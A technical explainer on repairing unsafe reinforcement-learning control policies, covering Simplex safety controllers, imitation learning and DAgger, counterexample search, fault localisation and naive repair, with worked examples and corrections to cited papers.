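# Repairing unsafe reinforcement learning policies with synthesised safe trajectories

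## What policy repair is and the ideas it rests on

Policy repair changes a trained control policy so that it meets a safety requirement it used to break. A control policy, or controller, is a function that maps the current state of a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, to its next action, such as a steering angle or a force. Engineers often obtain these functions by training a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward; in imitation learning, it learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Either way, the trained policy can perform its task well and still behave dangerously in some situations, often ones that its training did not cover. Repair generates examples of safe behaviour for the situations where the policy fails, then trains the existing policy further on them instead of starting from scratch. It also tries to leave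 the rest of the policy's behaviour unchanged.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates policy repair with a car taking a corner. A trained policy steers the car cleanly round one corner but lets it run out of its lane in a slightly different environment. An obvious remedy is to add a safety controller that checks the policy's commands and takes over when the car is about to leave the lane. This keeps the car in its lane, but control passes back and forth between the policy and the safety controller, so the path oscillates. The repaired policy drives without the safety controller, following a smooth curve that stays in the lane and close to the original path. The example is a sketch with no measurements behind it, but it is useful for distinguishing two easily confused faults: leaving the lane, which is a safety failure, and weaving within it, which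 is safe but undesirable.

### The same thing in symbols

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. For a car it might hold position, velocity and heading. The action u is another list, here acceleration and steering angle. A policy with parameters θ (the weights of the neural network) maps one to the other, u = π_θ(x). A dynamics model f predicts what happens next:

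xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Running a policy from a starting state x₀ means alternating the two functions. The policy gives the action u₀, the dynamics give the next state x₁, the policy gives u₁, and so on. This sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The model f may be approximate. In their driving experiment, Zhou and colleagues treat the simulator's real equations as unknown and use a simple bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel.

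A safety requirement is a condition on states, φ(x) ≤ 0. For lane-keeping, φ can be the car's distance from the middle of the lane minus half the lane's width. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.2 metres off centre is safe because φ = 1.2 − 1.75 = −0.55, but at 2 metres off centre it is unsafe because φ = 0.25.

A system can meet the safety condition now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car meets the condition because it has not hit anything yet, but no available action can prevent a crash. The paper also considers a vehicle whose maximum braking deceleration is one unit. At distance d from an obstacle and closing speed v, the vehicle can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d. If d > 0 but v² > 2d, it meets the condition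 now but cannot avoid a collision. Zhou and colleagues therefore require φ(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T, so their safety controller has to look T steps ahead.

### Simplex

The pairing that made the car weave is called the Simplex architecture, and it is much older than its use with neural networks. Zhou and colleagues credit it to Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), who applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. But Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had already described the idea in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They were worried about factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because one faulty upgrade could stop a plant, so they proposed running the new software live alongside a trusted safety unit that could take over. In one demonstration,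 a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and added any bugs they liked.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been verified. The fast program is allowed to reorder the items in the list but not to change them, and a quick check shows whether its output is in order. The system uses that output if it passes the check and runs bubble sort if it fails or the fast program runs out of time, so the final output is always correct, no matter how faulty the fast program is.

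Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. But a monitor can often check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command is carried out. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller builds on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by then. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the 747's control laws can handle.

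This design is attractive for anyone with a neural network to deploy because the safety argument depends on the backup and the switch. The argument therefore does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

Switching has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe chatter, in which the output jumps between two control laws. Chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and give passengers a rough ride. Designers can reduce it, for instance by blending the two commands near the boundary of the safe region. A conservative backup also tends to perform worse than the controller it replaces, and looking ahead at every step takes computing time. Repair aims to make switching less frequent by changing the policy itself so that it rarely proposes an unsafe action.

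### Why copying goes wrong

To get from occasional overrides to a better policy, repair borrows from imitation learning. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, records an expert performing the task, collects pairs of states and expert actions, and trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state. If π_E is the expert's policy, the aim is to minimise

E[ I{ π(x) ≠ π_E(x) } ], with x drawn from the states that the expert visits,

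where the indicator I{·} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore the rate of disagreement between learner and expert.

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of a car near the edge. When the learner makes a small mistake and drifts, it reaches a state that is rare in its data. Its next action is likely to be worse and take the car further out, so errors compound.

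Suppose a learner errs on 1% of the expert's states in a 50-step task and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first error. The chance that the first error falls on any given step is at most 0.01, and a first error on step t makes 50 − t + 1 steps wrong, including step t. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach 0.01 × (50 × 51)/2 = 12.75, compared with 0.5 if the mistakes stayed isolated. In this worst case, the expected number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, at least while the error rate is small.

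The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It begins like behavioural cloning, then runs the learner, records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, and asks the expert which action it would have taken in each. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The data now include states at the edge of the lane and the actions that lead back from it. If the expert can recover from a single wrong action with little loss, and the learner can fit the pooled data well, the performance lost to imperfect copying grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

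Naive repair uses much the same loop as DAgger, with the safety controller in place of the expert. Zhou and colleagues run the policy and the safety controller together, keep the corrected trajectories from every round, and retrain on all of them. In DAgger's later rounds the learner chooses most or all of the actions, whereas here the safety controller takes over at the dangerous moments. The recorded states are therefore ones the policy and controller reached together, and a policy that later runs alone can still stray beyond them. Running further rounds with the updated policy guards against this.

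### Two repair problems

Zhou and colleagues write the safety controller as a function π_safe(x, u), where x is the state and u is the action that the policy proposes. The controller returns u unchanged if some sequence of later actions would keep the system safe, and otherwise returns a substitute. An intervention is a step at which the controller's output differs from u.

The basic problem, policy repair, is to make interventions rare. In symbols, find the parameters θ that minimise

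E[ I{ π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) ≠ π_θ(x) } ]

Both the published conference paper and the extended preprint mistakenly have an equals sign where this formula has "≠". Taken literally, the printed version minimises agreement with the safety controller, so the best policy would need correcting at every step. The intention is clear from the paper's next sentence, which states that a repaired policy generates safe actions most of the time and the safety controller "rarely intervenes". The correction here is inferred from that sentence, as Zhou and colleagues do not appear to have issued one.

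Even in its correct form, the objective is incomplete because it does not reward driving. A car that stays parked in a safe place triggers no interventions.

Hence the stricter problem, minimally deviating repair. Let π_θ₀ be the original policy. The task is to minimise

E[ I{ π_θ(x) ≠ π_θ₀(x) } ], with x drawn from the states that the new policy visits,

subject to π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) = π_θ(x) for every state x.

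Suppose the corner takes 100 steps and the original policy needs 8 interventions to get round it. One candidate repair goes round at walking pace, needs no interventions, and differs from the original policy at every step. Another also needs no interventions but differs at only 12 steps. The two candidates score equally on the basic problem, but the second scores much better on the stricter one.

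The objective is again imitation learning, but the expert is the flawed policy itself. A human expert takes time to label each new state, whereas anyone who has the original policy can evaluate it at any state with very little computation. The objective can therefore average over the states the new policy visits, which behavioural cloning does not do. Some of the labels are the unsafe actions that made repair necessary, and the constraint is meant to exclude them.

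In practice, Zhou and colleagues depart from the literal definition in two ways. The definition requires safety in every state, which is impossible in states where no action can prevent a violation, so they interpret it as safety at every step of the new policy's trajectories. The definition also counts disagreements between the two policies, which is too crude for steering because a change of a thousandth of a degree counts as much as a swerve. Their algorithm instead uses the squared distance between the two policies' actions.

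Zhou and colleagues back the stricter problem with a theorem about what interventions cost. Take a task of H steps in which each state costs between 0 and 1, and assume that the original policy is optimal for that cost. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states of a trajectory. The extra cost of running the pair is then at most

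ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃(H − 1)H/2

They conclude that the loss can grow quadratically with the length of the task. The inequality holds, but the conclusion seems too strong. When the safety controller never intervenes, the pair follows the original trajectory and loses nothing. When it intervenes, the cost rises by at most 1 in each of at most H later states. The extra cost therefore cannot exceed ε₁H, which is linear. With H = 100 and all three probabilities at 0.1, this bound is 10, while the theorem's is about 515, even though the total cost of a trajectory in such a task cannot exceed 101. A loss of 10 is still worth avoiding, and a policy that copies the pair perfectly will have the same loss, so there is still a case for staying close to the original policy, though a more modest one.

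Minimally deviating repair depends on the original policy being good. The method cannot measure performance directly, so it uses closeness to the old actions as a proxy. This proxy can mislead, because a tiny change of steering matters a great deal near a cliff edge, while a large one may not matter in an empty car park. If the old policy drove badly in some harmless way, the repair will tend to preserve that too.

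### What the method assumes

The person doing the repair must be able to read and change the policy's parameters, θ. A neural network sealed inside a supplier's product cannot be repaired this way, even if its inputs and outputs are well documented. The policy must also be deterministic, giving one action per state, and differentiable in both the state and θ, so that one can calculate how a small change in either alters the action.

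The method also needs a dynamics model, because the safety controller uses it to predict future states and the later optimisation uses its derivatives. The model may be approximate or deliberately pessimistic. The safety requirement must be expressible as a function φ of the state, and there must be a safety controller that finds a safe action whenever the requirement can still be met.

Unlike most training methods, repair needs neither the original policy's training data nor the reward or cost function that defined the task. An operator who receives a finished network often lacks both. Constrained learning maximises reward subject to a limit on expected safety cost, so it cannot start without a reward function. Minimally deviating repair instead uses the old policy's actions as its only record of the task.

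## Finding where the policy fails and what to correct

To repair a policy, an engineer needs a precise statement of what the policy must not do, a starting state from which the policy does it, and the decision that led to the violation. The engineer usually begins with a sentence in plain language and must translate it into the condition φ(x) ≤ 0.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

In the mountain-car task, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, an underpowered car has to get from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. Zhou and colleagues also require that the car's velocity v not exceed 0.02 once its position p reaches 0.45, the hilltop. Their trained policy breaks this limit on every trajectory they plot.

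The car is unsafe only if it is at the top and also too fast. The smaller of two numbers is positive only when both are, so one suitable function is

φ(x) = min(p − 0.45, v − 0.02)

At p = 0.2 and v = 0.05, the car is fast but still climbing, and φ = min(−0.25, 0.03) = −0.25, which is safe. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.03, φ = min(0.05, 0.01) = 0.01, which is unsafe. At exactly p = 0.45, the formula counts any speed as safe, but starting the limit slightly earlier fixes this.

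A deadline is harder to express. Suppose a car loses traction, slides out of its lane and must return within five seconds. A condition on position alone can't express this, because the same position is acceptable after two seconds and unacceptable after six. One solution is to extend the state with a timer s that counts the seconds since the car left the lane and resets when it returns. The requirement is then φ(x) = s − 5 ≤ 0 at every step. But the timer jumps when it resets, which is awkward for an optimiser that relies on derivatives.

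Another solution is to enforce the ordinary lane condition only once the time is up. The car model in Zhou and colleagues' driving experiment advances in steps of 0.03 seconds, so the condition would apply from step 166, at 4.98 seconds. Unlike the timer, which lets the car return and slide out again, the delayed condition requires the car to stay in the lane from then on. Either way, the horizon T has to reach the deadline. A safety controller that looks 20 steps ahead predicts only 0.6 seconds of driving, which is too short to check whether the car will make it back.

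### Counterexamples, falsifiers and verifiers

A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, distinguish two kinds of algorithm that search for counterexamples, falsifiers and verifiers. Both report only genuine counterexamples, but a falsifier may miss some, while a verifier is guaranteed to finish and produce one whenever the policy is unsafe.

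A counterexample from either a verifier or a falsifier proves that the policy is unsafe. If a verifier finds no counterexample, the policy is safe, but a falsifier can miss failures. For example, if a policy fails from one starting state in every thousand, the chance that 200 random tests all miss the problem is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

Even a verifier's conclusion holds only for the dynamics model, starting states and horizon it was given. If the model overstates the car's grip, a policy proved safe in the model may still be unsafe on the road.

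Boetius and Leue describe a loop, common to many repair methods, that searches for counterexamples, changes the policy to remove them, and searches again. The loop keeps the old counterexamples so that a later change does not reintroduce an earlier failure. If a verifier does the searching and the loop stops, the final policy is safe, but in general the loop is not guaranteed to stop.

### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

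Each test means running a whole trajectory, so a good falsifier has to choose its tests carefully. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta search for failures by minimising a safety margin, g(p). Here p now stands for all the uncertain quantities in a test, such as the starting angle of a pendulum or the mass of a cart, each with an upper and lower bound. The margin g(p) is the smallest value of −φ along the resulting trajectory, and a negative margin means failure.

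The algorithm picks a value of p, runs the policy and records g(p). It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at every untried p and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model assumes that nearby values of p give similar margins. Starting from an assumed average of zero, after one test at p₁ the prediction at p is

mean = k · g(p₁), variance = 1 − k², where k = exp(−|p − p₁|²)

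The algorithm chooses the next test by maximising the expected improvement, E[max(0, g* − g(p))], where g* is the lowest margin so far. Suppose the first test gave a safe margin of 0.4. At a distance of 0.5 from that test, the model predicts a margin of 0.31 with variance 0.39, and the expected improvement is about 0.30. At a distance of 2, the first test provides almost no information, so the model predicts a margin of 0.01 with variance close to 1, and the expected improvement is about 0.63. The algorithm therefore tests the distant point. Once it has found a low margin, it shifts towards testing nearby points.

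Repair needs many failures, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single minimum. After each failure, the algorithm therefore finds the nearest points in each direction where the margin returns to zero and removes the box between them from the search. It does this only when the environment's random seed is fixed, because otherwise the same p could fail in one environment and succeed in another. The search ends when nothing is left to explore or after a set number of tests, which was 200 in the experiments.

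In *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compare this search with random sampling and a regular grid. The table gives the average number of failures per 200 tests.

| Task | Random | Grid | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 2 | 11 | 80.1 |
| Landing a lunar module | 1.7 | 3 | 40.9 |
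| Two-legged walking | 35.6 | 39 | 40.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 123.7 | 159 | 174.4 |

The advantage is large where random tests seldom find a failure, but it shrinks as they find failures more often. The counts probably overstate how varied the failures are, because the method is designed to run more tests near failures it has already found.

The paper's method of combining failure conditions needs correcting. In its lunar lander example, the craft must not tilt below −0.5 when it is less than 5 metres up. The paper adds the two conditions, (height − 5) + (angle + 0.5), and counts a negative total as a failure. But an upright lander at a height of 1 metre is safe and still scores −4 + 0.5 = −3.5. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta rescale the variables before adding them, which makes such errors less extreme but does not rule them out. A search that used this total to identify failures would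 not be a true falsifier. Taking the larger of the two terms solves the problem, because it is negative only when both are. Their later work with Soumyajit Dey combines conditions with minimum and maximum in this way.

### The selective update

After the search finds failures, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta train a small helper policy on them. The helper starts from states shortly before the first violation and learns from the original reward plus a penalty for breaking the requirement. They then train the original policy to imitate the helper's successful actions.

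The imitation step adapts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for policies that assign a probability to each action. PPO normally compares an action's probability after an update with its probability before, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a limit, here 20%. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead divide the original policy's probability by the helper's:

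r = π_old(a | x) / π_c(a | x)

where π_c is the helper. They also fix PPO's advantage, the weight that measures how much better an action is than average, at 1. The objective then reduces to min(r, 1.2). If the helper chooses "up" with probability 0.7 and the original policy with probability 0.1, r is about 0.14, and training keeps raising the original policy's probability until it reaches 0.84.

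The limit therefore no longer keeps the updated policy close to the policy under repair, because it measures distance from the helper instead. The small number of states and updates keeps the repair local. However, all states share the same network weights, so even a targeted update can alter behaviour in other states.

Another 200-test search found no failures in the repaired policies for cart-pole balancing, walking or lunar landing. Retraining from scratch with the counterexamples and a penalty left 0, 41 and 5 failures respectively, and took about three to four times as many training steps as repair. Repair's step count includes training the helper and updating the policy, but not training the original policy, which already existed. The helper on its own had 145 failures in walking, far more than the original policy, because it was trained only on the failures and never learned the ordinary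 task.

The paper is unclear about whether the repaired pendulum policy has counterexamples. The text reports none for any repaired policy, but the results table lists 89 for this one. The same row gives 89 for a different policy, so the figure may be a copying error, but the paper alone isn't enough to confirm this.

These were small simulated tasks, and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee and cannot handle requirements about timing, such as the five-second return. In 2023 they extended it to several cooperating agents. Other researchers have since studied how far before the violation the correction should begin, which the original method left vague.

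### Finding the decision at fault

The braking vehicle described earlier, from Hobbs and colleagues, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d. Suppose it gains or loses one unit of speed per step, starts 19.5 units from an obstacle, and follows a policy that accelerates twice before braking.

| Step | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 4 | 8 | accelerate |
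| 1 | 15 | 5 | 12.5 | accelerate |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6 | 18 | brake |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 12.5 | brake |

The vehicle hits the obstacle before step 4. Its last two actions were the best available, so an engineer who looked only at those would find nothing to correct. The mistake was to accelerate at step 1, when the vehicle could still have stopped with 2.5 units to spare. Momentum delays the crash because the action changes the speed at once, but the vehicle takes several steps to reach the obstacle.

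*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov et al., 2025) makes this idea precise for tasks in which an action can have several possible outcomes. In one task, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, and its attempts to speed up or slow down may fail. Here, a state is recoverable if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there, and unrecoverable otherwise. (The paper calls these states safe and unsafe, but those terms could be confused with φ.) A fault is a decision in a recoverable state to take an action that could lead directly to an unrecoverable one.

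They separate faults from what they call bugs. A bug is a recoverable state from which the policy may still fail. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the corner it turned 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even if it took the corner well, because a better policy could have avoided the crash from there. In the table, steps 0 and 1 are both bugs, but only the action at step 1 is a fault.

Locating a fault takes two stages. The first, fuzzing, runs the policy many times and picks chance outcomes that seem likely to lead to failure. The second takes a failed run and works backwards from its end, checking at each state whether any policy could still have avoided failure. In the vehicle's run, steps 3 and 2 are unrecoverable and step 1 is recoverable, so the fault is the decision at step 1. When outcomes are random, the check has to continue to the start of the run, because a lucky outcome can bring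 the system back from an unrecoverable state and the policy can then commit another fault.

The best of their algorithms for this check, TarjanSafe, tries each action and follows all its possible outcomes. A state is recoverable if some action leads only to recoverable states. An endless loop also counts as safe if it contains no failure. The algorithm stores its results, so working backwards is efficient because the later states have already been checked. In the experiments, it found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one.

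TarjanSafe can take exponential time on unfavourable problems. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, construct a task with d layers and only 2d + 2 states where it must follow 2^d separate paths. With 30 layers, this is 62 states and over a billion paths. Their replacement, iPI, starts from an initial policy and changes it only where it finds unrecoverable states. iPI avoids the exponential growth and is about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks.

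*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) adds fault fixing and verification to this analysis, making it a complete repair loop. The policies are sets of decision trees, not neural networks. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. To fix a fault, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the scores that forces a different choice in that state. The new choice may also be a fault, which a later round can find and fix.

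In one logistics task, the original policy could fail from every starting state. After the loop had fixed 203 faults, a verifier proved the policy safe, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 85% to 100%. Forbidding the same 203 decisions without adjusting the shared scores left 79% of starting states unsafe, so most of the benefit came from generalising to similar situations. In one block-stacking task, repair made the policy safe from every starting state tested, but its success rate fell from 92% to 37% because it started cycling through the same states.

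The guarantee that each listed fault gets a different action depends on the trees. A state uses only one leaf of each tree, so the optimiser can identify exactly which numbers to change, whereas in a neural network any weight may affect the decision.

### When changing the actions cannot help

Retraining cannot make an unrecoverable state safe, because no safe trajectory starts from it. In the braking example, every sequence of actions from step 2 ends in a collision, so training data that starts there could at best teach the policy to collide at a lower speed. The correction has to change what the policy does at step 1 or earlier, so that the vehicle never reaches the unrecoverable state.

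When actions have uncertain outcomes, "unrecoverable" means only that no policy can rule out failure, so none can satisfy a requirement that forbids failure altogether. The vehicle might still avoid failure by luck, and a better policy might improve its odds.

If the starting state is unrecoverable, there is no earlier decision to correct. One of Cascioli and colleagues' tasks puts the truck on an icy road where no policy is certain to be safe, and repair leaves the share of unsafe starting states at 100%. The remedy then has to come from outside the policy, through better brakes, a lower starting speed or a weaker requirement. Zhou and colleagues note that when their safety controller finds no safe sequence of actions, it can still warn of the violation T steps ahead, which leaves time for more drastic measures.

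A safety controller with a longer horizon can warn earlier. In the braking example, a controller that looks two steps ahead would allow the acceleration at step 1, because the vehicle is still clear of the obstacle at steps 2 and 3. It would detect the danger only at step 2, when no safe action remains. It needs to look three steps ahead to reject the acceleration while there is still time to brake.

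A policy may be unable to finish its task even from a recoverable state. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish states with a safe route to the goal from those where the agent can stay safe only by giving up the goal. They first train on a mixture of reward and safety penalty. For the failures that remain, they drop the reward and train only for safety, starting just before the violation. Their 2021 method did not treat these states separately, so it could keep looking for a safe route to the goal where none existed.

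## Producing safe trajectories and training on them directly

Finding the decision at fault shows an engineer where the policy needs a different action, but not what that action should be. Zhou and colleagues get the action from the safety controller, which corrects the policy as the system runs. They record the corrected trajectories and train the policy on them.

### The predictive safety controller

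Zhou and colleagues build their safety controller around the dynamics model. At every step, the controller goes through up to three stages:

1. Simulate the policy for T steps. If all the predicted states are safe, carry out the policy's action.
2. Otherwise, look for any sequence of later actions that keeps the system safe after the policy's action. If one exists, carry out the policy's action anyway.
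3. If none exists, search again with the first action left open, and carry out the first action of the sequence found.

The controller intervenes only in stage 3. It then discards the rest of the sequence and starts again from the next state. Stage 1 needs only the policy and the model, so the slower search runs only when the policy is heading towards an unsafe state.

Stage 2 is a feasibility problem, which means that any solution will do:

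find u₁, …, u_{T−1} such that

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) for t = 0, …, T − 1

φ(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T

u₀ = π_θ(x₀)

Stage 3 is the same problem without the last line.

The braking vehicle from the previous section illustrates this process. Its policy accelerates twice and then brakes. Suppose the vehicle can also hold its speed and the controller looks four steps ahead. At step 0, the vehicle is 19.5 units from the obstacle at speed 4. Under the policy, the model predicts distances of 15, 9.5, 4 and −0.5, the last of which is a collision. But if the vehicle accelerates once and then brakes, the predicted distances are 15, 10.5, 7 and 4.5, so the controller allows the first acceleration.

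At step 1, the vehicle is 15 units away at speed 5, and the policy's next action is to accelerate again. Even with full braking afterwards, the distances would be 9.5, 4 and −0.5. The controller therefore allows the first action to change, finds that braking at once gives distances of 10.5, 7, 4.5 and 3, and brakes.

The controller intervened at the last step where it could still help. This leaves the policy as much freedom as possible, but the policy will later learn from corrections that are late and abrupt.

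The controller needs a long enough horizon to choose a safe substitute. With T = 3, it would still reject the second acceleration, but it might hold speed instead, because the predicted distances of 10, 5.5 and 2 are all safe. One step later, the vehicle is 10 units from the obstacle but needs 12.5 to stop, so the state is unrecoverable. Zhou and colleagues assume that the safety controller succeeds whenever the requirement can be met, which does not hold if the horizon is too short.

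Making the horizon long enough for the vehicle to come to a full stop solves the problem. So does a stricter condition on the predicted states, here v² ≤ 2d, which excludes states where the vehicle is still clear of the obstacle but can no longer stop in time. With that condition, a one-step horizon is enough.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster verification and repair are when the method knows the unrecoverable states, called the losing set. The method searches for safe continuations, and Kresse and colleagues applied it to a car that must not hit the vehicle ahead. When it started with only the collision states and learned nothing about the losing set along the way, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average. With the exact losing set, they took 3 seconds, and every search was one step deep.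 A formula gives the losing set for this car, but Kresse and colleagues point out that exact computation can be intractable, and for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can do it.

### Which safe action?

A violent correction can solve the feasibility problem as well as a gentle one. If steering two degrees left and steering twenty degrees left both keep the car in its lane, both are solutions. Zhou and colleagues' solver starts from the trajectory it simulated for the policy and changes it step by step, so it may well stop at a nearby solution, but the problem does not require this.

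Other safety controllers build a preference in. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use one that chooses the safe action u closest to the proposed action, by minimising ½‖u − u_proposed‖². It doesn't simulate the future. Instead it limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle, in proportion to the remaining distance h:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

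With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the safety margin may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 0.5 metres away at up to 0.5 metres per second. The corrections therefore tend to start early and small. In the simpler model, where a robot sets its velocity directly, this rule also guarantees that a safe action exists at every step if the robot starts in a safe state.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) applies nearly the same loop as Zhou and colleagues to walking robots. Its filter predicts the outcome of the planned footholds, searches for alternatives only if it predicts a violation, and carries out the first step of the new plan. But its optimiser also maximises the task reward, so it favours safe plans that move the robot towards its destination. This needs a reward function, which someone repairing a finished policy may not have.

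### When the controller finds no safe action

If stage 3 has no solution, then according to the model a violation within T steps is unavoidable. A solver that insisted on the constraints would return nothing, and the system would still need an action. Zhou and colleagues therefore turn the safety condition into a penalty,

Σ exp(M φ(xₜ)), summed over the predicted steps,

where M is a large number that may differ from step to step. The solver now always returns a trajectory, namely the one with the lowest penalty it has found. A car that cannot avoid leaving its lane can at least leave it by less.

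The penalty rises smoothly across the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Take the lane requirement from the first section, with φ in metres and M = 50. A car well inside the lane, at φ = −0.55, incurs practically no penalty, and a car 25 centimetres over the line incurs about 270,000. But a car exactly on the line incurs 1 and one a centimetre over incurs 1.65, so removing a small violation reduces the penalty only slightly. The controller therefore has to check the returned trajectory against φ(xₜ) ≤ 0 before treating it as safe.

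The solver can also fail to find a safe trajectory when one exists, because it improves an existing trajectory by small changes and can get stuck. If the simulated car is skidding towards the right of an obstacle, the solver may never find the safe route on the left. Some interventions will therefore replace actions that were acceptable.

A robot that controls its acceleration can coast into a state where no available acceleration satisfies the constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues handle this infeasibility with a slack variable s, the amount by which an action falls short of the constraint. The filter minimises s² together with the distance from the proposed action. If a robot would have to decelerate by 7 units to satisfy the constraint and can manage only 6, then s = 1 and the robot brakes as hard as it can.

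Either device keeps the system running, but it also records actions that are only the least bad available. Naive repair has no step that removes them before training. An engineer could test each recorded trajectory against φ and drop those that fail. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-based filter to imitate a better-informed teacher, and similarly discards every sample for which the teacher's solver did not reach an optimal solution.

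### Naive repair

Given a safety controller, naive repair takes only a few lines. It starts from the original policy, with parameters θ₀, and in round i does the following:

1. Run the policy and the safety controller together to produce a set Γᵢ of trajectories.
2. If the controller never replaced an action in Γᵢ, stop and return the policy along with these trajectories.
3. Otherwise, pool Γ₀, Γ₁, …, Γᵢ and retrain the policy to reproduce the recorded actions:

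θᵢ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ e(x, u; π_θ) ], with (x, u) drawn from the pool,

where e measures the error between the policy's action at x and the recorded action u. If interventions are still occurring after a maximum number of rounds, the algorithm returns the latest policy with an empty set of trajectories, to mark the repair as incomplete. Apart from the safety controller's part in driving, this is the DAgger loop.

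Meeting the stopping rule is weak evidence of safety when each round has few trajectories. Zhou and colleagues collected 20 trajectories per round for the mountain car and 10 for the driving task. A policy that still needs an intervention in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without one, and a 60% chance of completing 10. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs need an intervention, an engineer would have to see 299 consecutive runs without one.

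The recorded action u is the one the system carried out. This matters because if the policy proposes driving into a wall, the controller brakes, and a learning algorithm records the proposal with the safe outcome, the algorithm will learn that driving at walls is harmless. Gadipudi and colleagues saw this when they used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated robots to cross an arena while a filter corrected the robots' actions. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learned only from the actions carried out, reduced this to 8.0%.

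The remaining 8% suggests a weakness that naive repair also has. An effective safety controller keeps the system away from dangerous states, so the data contain few examples of how to escape from them. Gadipudi and colleagues added examples by constructing states in which robots were close to, and moving towards, an obstacle, a wall or one another. They ran the filter on each state to get an action, without having to run the robots there. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. All the policies were trained with three robots.

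| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with the filter running | 98.3 | 100 |
| IQL on the actions carried out | 8.0 | 100 |
| Filter's actions at invented states only | 0 | 2.0 |
| IQL and invented states | 0 | 7.0 |

Adding the invented states improved safety but, with three robots, lowered the share that reached their goals from 99.9% with IQL alone to 93.4%. These policies also learned from scratch, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repair. But the same remedy would be easy to add to naive repair, because its safety controller can also supply an action for any recoverable state.

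*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions* gets extra states by recording some runs with the filter's corrections applied and others in which the original policy drives uncorrected. It labels both with the filter's actions. In a simulator, where collisions do no harm, this brings the data closer to what DAgger would collect.

Another problem is that most actions in the pool are the policy's own. If a corner takes 100 steps and the controller intervenes in 8, the other 92 recorded actions come from the policy, so the policy would match 92% of the data without learning anything. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions* has the same problem with its student filter, which receives the original policy's action as an input and can score well by copying it. The paper therefore also trains the student to predict whether the teacher would intervene. Gadipudi and colleagues give more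 weight to the steps at which the filter intervened.

On the other hand, only the 92 uncorrected actions keep the new policy close to the old one in naive repair, and they do so weakly. From the second round on, the uncorrected actions come from the retrained policy, so the original policy's choices make up a shrinking share of the pool. The uncorrected actions also give the network no information about which of several safe actions the original policy would have come closest to choosing.

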